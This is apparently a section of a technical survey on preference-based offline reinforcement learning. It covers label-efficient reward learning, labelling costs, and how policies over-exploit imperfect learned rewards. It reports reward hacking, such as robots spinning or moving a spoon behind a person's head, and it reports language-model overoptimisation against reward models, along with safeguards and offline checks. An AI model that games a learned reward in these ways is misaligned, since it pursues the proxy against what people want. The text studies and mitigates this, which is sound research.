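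### Labels that nobody gives

LEASE, which uses its own reward model to label simulated segments, keeps only pairs on which that model is confident and its networks agree.

The filter keeps labels that are more likely to be right but change the reward less. If the reward model predicts a preference with probability 0.95 and then treats it as certain, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward gap has a magnitude of only 0.05. For a pair predicted at 0.5, the magnitude would be 0.5, but the label would be a guess. Training on confident labels can make the reward model more consistent across the dataset, but if the model is wrong about what people want, its labels repeat the error.

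Wang and colleagues use labels from other tasks to label pairs in a new one. In their robot-arm experiments, people made 100 comparisons on each of two or three related tasks, such as opening a door or closing a window. A network converts each segment into a short list of numbers, and the program subtracts one segment's list from the other's to represent how the two differ. A second network compresses these differences so that those from different tasks overlap. To label a new pair, the program finds the old pairs with the most similar compressed differences and takes a vote among their labels. The resulting label counts for less if the vote is split or the new pair is unlike any in the old tasks.

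In simulation, policies trained this way matched or beat policies trained on scripted labels for the new task. When the related tasks used a different robot, success rates fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. On a physical arm, the policies stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10, compared with 2 of 10 and 1 of 10 for an earlier transfer method. Ten trials per task are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but these are some of the few results in this field from outside a simulator.

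The method needs fewer labels but requires new trials, because the policy for the new task learns by acting. An offline team would need to match old pairs with pairs from its fixed recordings, which these experiments don't test. The method also assumes that people want similar things in the old and new tasks. Preferences for direct, smooth movement may carry over from closing a window to sweeping, but a preference that appears in none of the old tasks can't carry over.

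### Learning the environment before the task

Most of what an agent has to learn doesn't depend on people's preferences. Recordings without rewards contain information about where each action leads. If the agent learns this first, the comparisons only have to identify the task.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* does this with two networks. $F$ describes where an action leads under a given policy, and $B$ describes a state. Both produce lists of numbers, and training adjusts them until their product approximates how often the agent will later visit each state, with later visits discounted. Value is the sum of these visits multiplied by the reward in each state, so it takes a simple form:

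$$Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z)\cdot z, \qquad z = \text{average of } B(s)\,r(s)$$

The vector $z$ contains all the information the agent needs about the reward, in at most a few hundred numbers. If $B$ had only two entries, one for closeness to the exit and one for speed, the task of reaching the exit would be $z = (1, 0)$ and the task of moving fast would be $z = (0, 1)$. During pre-training, the agent learns to act well for many values of $z$.

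The program then uses the comparisons to find the right $z$, without fitting a separate reward network. It averages $B$ over each segment and turns $z$ towards the averages of preferred segments and away from those of rejected ones. Because the networks are fixed, this is a much smaller problem than training a reward network from scratch.

Finding $z$ alone, with the networks fixed, gave an average return of 663 on the four-legged robot and 69 in the point maze. Continuing to train the networks alongside $z$ raised these averages to 847 and 571. The strongest standard preference method on each task reached 631 and 338, respectively.

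The method also beat approaches that had access to true rewards, but those approaches used the rewards of 10,000 steps to specify the task and did no further training for it, so the result doesn't show that comparisons are more informative than rewards. A fair test of what is lost by using comparisons instead of rewards would require fine-tuning the same networks with the true reward.

Results with human labels are less one-sided. With 100 human comparisons on a pen-turning task, the method scored 70 against a competing method's 76 when the recordings came from people, and 89 against 75 when they came from a policy that imitates people. With 200 human comparisons on a button-pressing task, the method's success rate was 71 per cent, against 70 per cent for LiRE.

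Pre-training took about 20 hours on a graphics card, and fine-tuning took another 10 hours for each task. Every task with the same robot can share the pre-training, so the approach best suits a team teaching one robot many tasks. It also needs plenty of varied recordings. The main experiments used 5 million steps per environment.

### What the labels cost

At five seconds per answer, the slower end of the range for Christiano and colleagues' contractors, 2,000 comparisons take

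$$2{,}000 \times 5 \text{ seconds} = 10{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 2.8 \text{ hours}$$

Five seconds per comparison is a plausible minimum for Yuan and colleagues' locomotion clips, which last four seconds each (200 steps at 50 frames per second). Watching the two clips one after the other would take at least eight seconds, or 4.4 hours for the set. At five seconds per comparison and an assumed wage of 20 dollars an hour, each task would cost 56 dollars. All 29 tasks would take 81 hours and cost about 1,600 dollars.

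Quality control adds to the labeling time. If a filter discards one answer in five, 2,000 usable labels require 2,500 answers, or about 3.5 hours. Workers also need time to read instructions and study examples. Yuan and colleagues asked those who judged Atari games to play for at least ten minutes first.

Reducing the number of labels may save little time when the clips are short and anyone can judge them. Ten comparisons take less than a minute to answer, but a run of *OPRIDE* takes about 1.1 hours on a graphics card, and a person has to be available whenever the next question is ready. Using fewer labels matters far more when each judgement is slow or requires an expert. A doctor who needed ten minutes to compare two courses of treatment would spend 333 hours on 2,000 comparisons, but only five hours on 30.

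## Relying too much on an imperfect learned reward

A policy relies too much on a learned reward when the reward has more influence than its accuracy justifies. If an inaccurate bonus sends a robot down the worse of two routes, the same weight on a more accurate bonus could be harmless. In the standard offline procedure, the learned reward has full influence, so even a small average error can make the policy much worse.

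### Overestimated steps

Offline algorithms join pieces of different recordings, and overestimating the reward for one step can make a bad join look good. Tu and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that starts at A or B, passes through C or D, and ends at E or F. The learned reward is right except on the step from D to E, where it is 3 instead of 2.

| Recorded trip | True return | Learned return |
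|---|---|---|
| A, C, E | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| A, D, F | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |
| B, D, E | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| B, D, F | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 |

The learned reward ranks all four trips correctly. But a learner that starts at A can join the first half of the second trip to the last half of the third. This route through D has a learned return of 3.5, higher than the 3 for going through C. Its true return is 2.5, so the robot loses 0.5.

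Pessimism about missing data doesn't prevent this, because the recordings contain both steps. More comparisons between the same trips don't help either, because the step from D to E appears only in the best trip. That trip wins every comparison, so training with hard labels keeps raising that step's reward.

Tu and colleagues' method, DTR, limits how freely the learner can join recordings. It uses a decision transformer, a network that imitates recorded actions but takes a target return as an extra input. In training, the target is the learned return that the recording went on to collect. Given a high target at A, the network copies the trip through C, because the recorded trips from A returned 3 and 0.5. DTR then adds a value function $Q$ with a weight that starts at zero and grows steadily during training:

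$$\text{policy loss} = \text{imitation error} - \lambda\,Q$$

The policy therefore learns from whole recordings first and from joined ones later. DTR also trains three reward networks, normalises each output and averages the results. The table shows average scores on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, with 2,000 crowd comparisons for each. The implicit Q-learning score comes from Yuan and colleagues.

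| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | 73.3 |
| Decision transformer only | 67.5 |
| Decision transformer and values, constant weight | 78.3 |
| The same with a growing weight | 80.3 |
| The same with a constant weight and normalised networks | 79.6 |
| DTR (growing weight and normalised networks) | 82.9 |

Imitation alone does worse than implicit Q-learning, so giving up most joins does more harm than good on average. The result depends on the recordings. The decision transformer scores 111 against implicit Q-learning's 94 on Hopper medium-expert, where half of the data are worth copying whole, but 67 against 87 on the more mixed Hopper medium-replay.

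Nearly half of DTR's lead over implicit Q-learning comes from one dataset, Hopper medium, where DTR scores 91 and implicit Q-learning scores 51. A different algorithm scored above 90 on that dataset with entirely wrong rewards, so the gain there may have little to do with handling reward errors. The six robot-hand datasets are better evidence, and on those DTR averages 49, compared with 38 for implicit Q-learning and 41 for the decision transformer.

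Tu and colleagues also trained on the true rewards, which shows how much the safeguards lower the score when the reward is right. The growing weight barely lowered it, but normalising the rewards lowered it considerably.

*STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) limits overestimation in both the learned reward and the value estimates. It replaces hard preference labels with soft ones, so the reward gap between two segments has a finite target. It also adds a second value function that uses only recorded actions, which keeps the policy from relying on high value estimates for actions not in the data.

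In a running task with online training, STAR overestimated the true values by 7 per cent, compared with 25 and 32 per cent for two earlier methods. Offline, with human labels, it beat DTR by about 3 points on each of three groups of tasks. Scores on single AntMaze datasets vary by 10 points or more between runs, so a 3-point gap could be due to chance. The softer labels also shrink large differences. Bai and colleagues found that softening the labels too much biased the reward, and that tasks with more feedback did best with harder labels.

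### Rewards that depend on the wrong features

A learned reward can predict people's preferences almost perfectly and still lead to useless behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) learned rewards for three simulated robot tasks, using 52,326 scripted comparisons for each. They then trained policies online on either the learned reward or the true one.

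| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In almost every recording of the feeding task, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front. The network's inputs include the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. The reward should depend on the spoon's distance from the mouth, regardless of side. But the network learned a reward that keeps rising as the spoon moves past the mouth, so the robot got the most reward by moving the spoon towards the back of the person's head. On the recordings, this reward and the correct one give nearly the same rankings.

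In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Fast joint movement correlated slightly with high reward in the recordings, and spinning took the joint speeds far beyond the recorded range. The spinning policy had a learned return of 45.0, while a policy that reached the target had 3.4. The failure therefore came from the learned reward rather than from reinforcement learning.

Removing inputs irrelevant to the task, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help with feeding, because the reward for that task needs the misleading input. Missing inputs also do harm. When the reward network couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and the success rate fell to 4 per cent. A policy that couldn't observe the food either still succeeded 99 per cent of the time when trained on the true reward.

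An offline policy would probably fail less dramatically, because a pessimistic algorithm limits how far the policy can exploit a wrong feature. It avoids joint speeds that no recording contains, and it won't move the spoon behind the head if no recording does. But it would still favour the faster recorded movements, because pessimism doesn't correct the reward.

A better remedy is to compare behaviour in which the right and wrong features differ. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tests this with gridworld tasks. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. Recorded agents usually stop at the goal, so still water predicts success, and a network may learn to reward still water anywhere. A recording of an agent that stops elsewhere would show still water without success.

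Chen and colleagues' method picks the recordings whose place in a ranked list would be most informative about the reward, then derives comparisons from the list, much as LiRE does. On a task with lava, the average return rose from 8.7 with random pairs to 17.7, mainly because fewer of the five training runs learned the wrong goal. They describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong, and every method did badly on a task with doors. The policies also learned online. In offline learning, no choice of questions can help if the two features always appear together in the dataset.

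### Too much optimisation

Over-optimisation is the point at which further training raises the learned reward but lowers the true one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of people to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and optimised a language model against the smaller models.

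They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original. The simplest method, best-of-n, samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Its gain in true reward follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ determines how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ determines how soon errors in the learned reward make it fall. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. At $d = 4$ the gain is back to zero. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

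More comparisons gave higher true rewards and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000, however, reward models of every size did little better than chance. That threshold is for judging text, and simulated robots have learned from far fewer comparisons. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same ones four times made no difference. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It kept the policy closer to the original but didn't give more true reward at the same distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

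Training a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Suppose each possible answer has an independent reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The gain over the original policy is then at most

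$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of answers that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. With $p = 1$ and no limit on $K$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling from 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2.

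Results from experiments with comparison sets of those sizes fitted the predicted shape well. The best true reward that best-of-n could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, although $\log M$ fitted the results for the smallest reward model almost as well. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels. Aouad and colleagues left tests with people and with policy training to future work.

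If the law holds more widely, the safe KL divergence from the original policy grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 would only double it. Robots may do better, because the theory treats each option's reward as unrelated to the others. Neighbouring positions in a maze usually have similar rewards, so comparing some positions can also help estimate the rewards of positions nobody compared.

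### Comparisons gathered only in advance

Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the feedback at the start of training, using scripted comparisons in place of human answers. The reward then stayed fixed while the policy kept learning online, and the results were poor and sometimes bizarre. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they repeated the same rally endlessly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback generally has to continue while the policy learns.

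Their explanation is that the policy's behaviour changes during training, so a reward fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the task. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the same pattern in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Reward models trained on a fixed set of comparisons were reliable on trajectories similar to those in the set but did badly on unfamiliar ones near the current policy. They address this by exploring that region and asking for preferences there, which an offline team can't do.

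Offline learning need not fail in the same way. The early comparisons in Christiano and colleagues' test came from a policy that could barely play, while an offline dataset may include expert behaviour. People can compare segments from the same recordings that the policy will train on, and a pessimistic algorithm keeps the policy close to those recordings. Comparisons drawn from recordings of complete Pong games could include winning shots. But if the agent did learn an endless rally, nobody would see it in time to correct the reward.

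### How much influence to allow

Several safeguards reduce the learned reward's influence, but each has a drawback when that reward is correct. The table shows the results of applying four of them to the robot at A, whose learned reward for the step from D to E is 3 instead of 2. The disagreement penalty subtracts one standard deviation of three networks' predictions. Those predictions are 2, 3 and 4 for the step from D to E, and all three are the same for every other step. The bounded reward passes each step's reward through the logistic function. The last row uses the blending method of Geng and colleagues with $\beta = 0.25$ and no discounting.

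| Safeguard | Total through C | Total through D | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3.5 | D |
| Recorded actions only | 3 | 3.5 | D |
| Disagreement penalty | 3 | 2.68 | C |
| Bounded reward | 1.61 | 1.58 | C |
| Blended values | 3 | 2.75 | C |

The last three safeguards correct the mistake. But if the step from D to E really is worth 3, these safeguards make the robot miss the better route and lose 0.5.

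**Supported actions.** *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies* (Xu, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy choose only actions close to the recorded ones. An earlier version, *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (2024), explains how. A network learns to imitate the recordings, and the policy may change each part of the imitated action by at most $r$. If the imitated action is a push of 0.3 and $r$ is 0.1, the policy can push with anything from 0.2 to 0.4.

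Unlike a KL penalty, this limit holds however high the learned reward is elsewhere. It relies on actions near the imitated one being safe. But if half the recordings turn left at a junction and half turn right, a network that outputs a single action may learn to drive straight into the wall. The limit also rules out any improvement that needs a push of 0.5, even when the learned reward is right. Xu and colleagues report policies that always outperformed the recorded behaviour, but these policies were trained online, so only the comparisons were offline.

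A policy can exploit a soft penalty as well as a learned reward. Tien and colleagues added a KL penalty to the learned reward, using a separate network to estimate the divergence. The policies got worse, which the researchers attribute to the policies exploiting the penalty too.

**Disagreement between reward models.** Penalising disagreement assumes that the networks disagree where they are wrong. Because comparisons don't determine a reward's zero point, the program must first put the networks' rewards on a common scale, or they will seem to disagree everywhere. Aouad and colleagues mention combining reward models as one way to reduce over-optimisation. The penalty won't detect an error that all the networks share. For example, every network trained on the feeding data could learn to reward moving past the mouth, and the penalty would be zero. When the learned reward is right, the penalty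 falls mostly on good steps that few comparisons cover.

**Bounded rewards.** *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) limits how much a language model can gain from a very high score. It compares the score $r$ of a new answer with the scores of $M$ reference answers:

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}}^m)}}$$

Each term is the reward model's predicted chance that people prefer the new answer to that reference. An answer that scores 4 above a single reference gets 0.98, and one that scores 10 above gets almost exactly 1, so raising the score further adds little.

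The method assumes that very high scores are more likely to be errors than real improvements. It suits a language model, which gets one score per answer, better than a robot whose rewards are summed over many steps. Suppose one route has step rewards of 6 and 0, and another has 2 and 2. The first route has the higher total, 6 against 4, but after each step's reward is bounded it has the lower one, 1.50 against 1.76. The bounded reward is also always positive, which favours longer runs.

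Geng and colleagues' method blends the estimated value of the next state with the reward collected in the rest of the recording. The recorded trip from A to D continued to F and earned nothing more, which lowers the value of going to D. The method assumes that recorded behaviour is a fair guide to what will follow. Blending weakens joins between recordings, including good ones, and in this example any $\beta$ above one sixth rules out the route through D. Geng and colleagues used the benchmarks' own rewards, so their gains don't show how well blending handles errors in a learned reward.

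*Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) trains the policy on $r + z(s,a)f(s,a)$, where $f$ is the added reward and $z$ is a learned weight that can differ between states and actions. The method adjusts $z$ to increase the policy's true return, so it could learn to ignore the added reward in states where it misleads the policy and use it everywhere else. A helpful added reward can keep its full weight, so in principle the only drawback is extra computing time.

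The method needs the true reward $r$, but teams usually collect comparisons because they don't have it. Even if the dataset contains a correct but sparse reward, an offline program still has to estimate each policy's return without running the policy. Using a potential removes the need to find a weight that preserves the best policy, but Bahrpeyma notes that potentials can also seriously impair learning in some settings.

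Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add a learned correction to a hand-written reward and penalise corrections that seem unnecessary. Where people have made no comparisons, a small correction keeps the reward close to the hand-written one, while a reward learned from scratch could take any value. This helps if the hand-written reward is roughly right, but if it is badly wrong, the penalties slow down corrections that the comparisons support.

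All these safeguards except the last two also have a strength that someone must choose in advance, and good settings vary widely between datasets. Tu and colleagues set the maximum weight on the values to 3 for Hopper medium-replay but to 0.001 for one of the door-opening datasets. They could compare settings by running policies in a simulator, but a team without one needs another way to notice when the learned reward has too much influence.

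### Checks without live trials

Accuracy on unseen comparisons, the most common check, is a poor guide if those comparisons come from the same recordings as the training comparisons. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, some rewards with 99.5 per cent accuracy trained worse policies than others with 98.5 per cent. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that language reward models with equal losses on new comparisons withstand optimisation equally well. The results may differ because Gao and colleagues' comparisons used answers from the same language model they later optimised. Low accuracy is still a good reason to stop, because it shows that the reward doesn't fit even familiar behaviour.

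A high predicted return doesn't show that a policy works, either, since the spinning robot had one. If a new policy's predicted return is thirteen times that of the best recording, an error is more likely than a breakthrough. Evaluating the policy offline with the same learned reward can reveal inflated value estimates, but it repeats any error in the reward.

Researchers who know the true reward can measure how far a learned reward is from it, but the choice of data can reverse the result. Tien and colleagues used EPIC, a distance that ignores differences in scale and potential-based shaping. Rewards fitted to noisy answers looked closer to the true reward than rewards fitted to clean ones on the data used for reward learning, but further from it on data from the trained policies. An offline team can't calculate either distance. It can instead fit two rewards to separate halves of the comparisons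 and check whether they disagree on the actions that the new policy favours, though rewards that agree may still share an error.

Calculating how the learned reward changes with each input can reveal errors of that kind. Tien and colleagues did this and found that the reward rose with joint speed in the reaching task. The calculation needs only the network and the recordings, but interpreting it requires a person who knows that speed shouldn't matter. The method is harder to use with images, where no single input represents speed.

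The constant-reward control can also help if the team compares the two policies' actions instead of their scores. The states where the actions differ most are worth examining, although the comparison doesn't show which action is better.

People can check the learned rewards, at least where recordings exist. The program can find the recorded steps that matter most to the new policy's choices, and people can then make new comparisons of those steps. For the robot at A, they would compare the step from D to E with the step from C to E. The learned rewards are 3 and 2 but the true rewards are equal, so about 20 answers would usually be enough to expose the error. This is the closest an offline team can come to Christiano and colleagues' continuing feedback. It doesn't work for behaviour that no recording shows, so a policy that depends on such behaviour needs a supervised trial before anyone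 relies on it.
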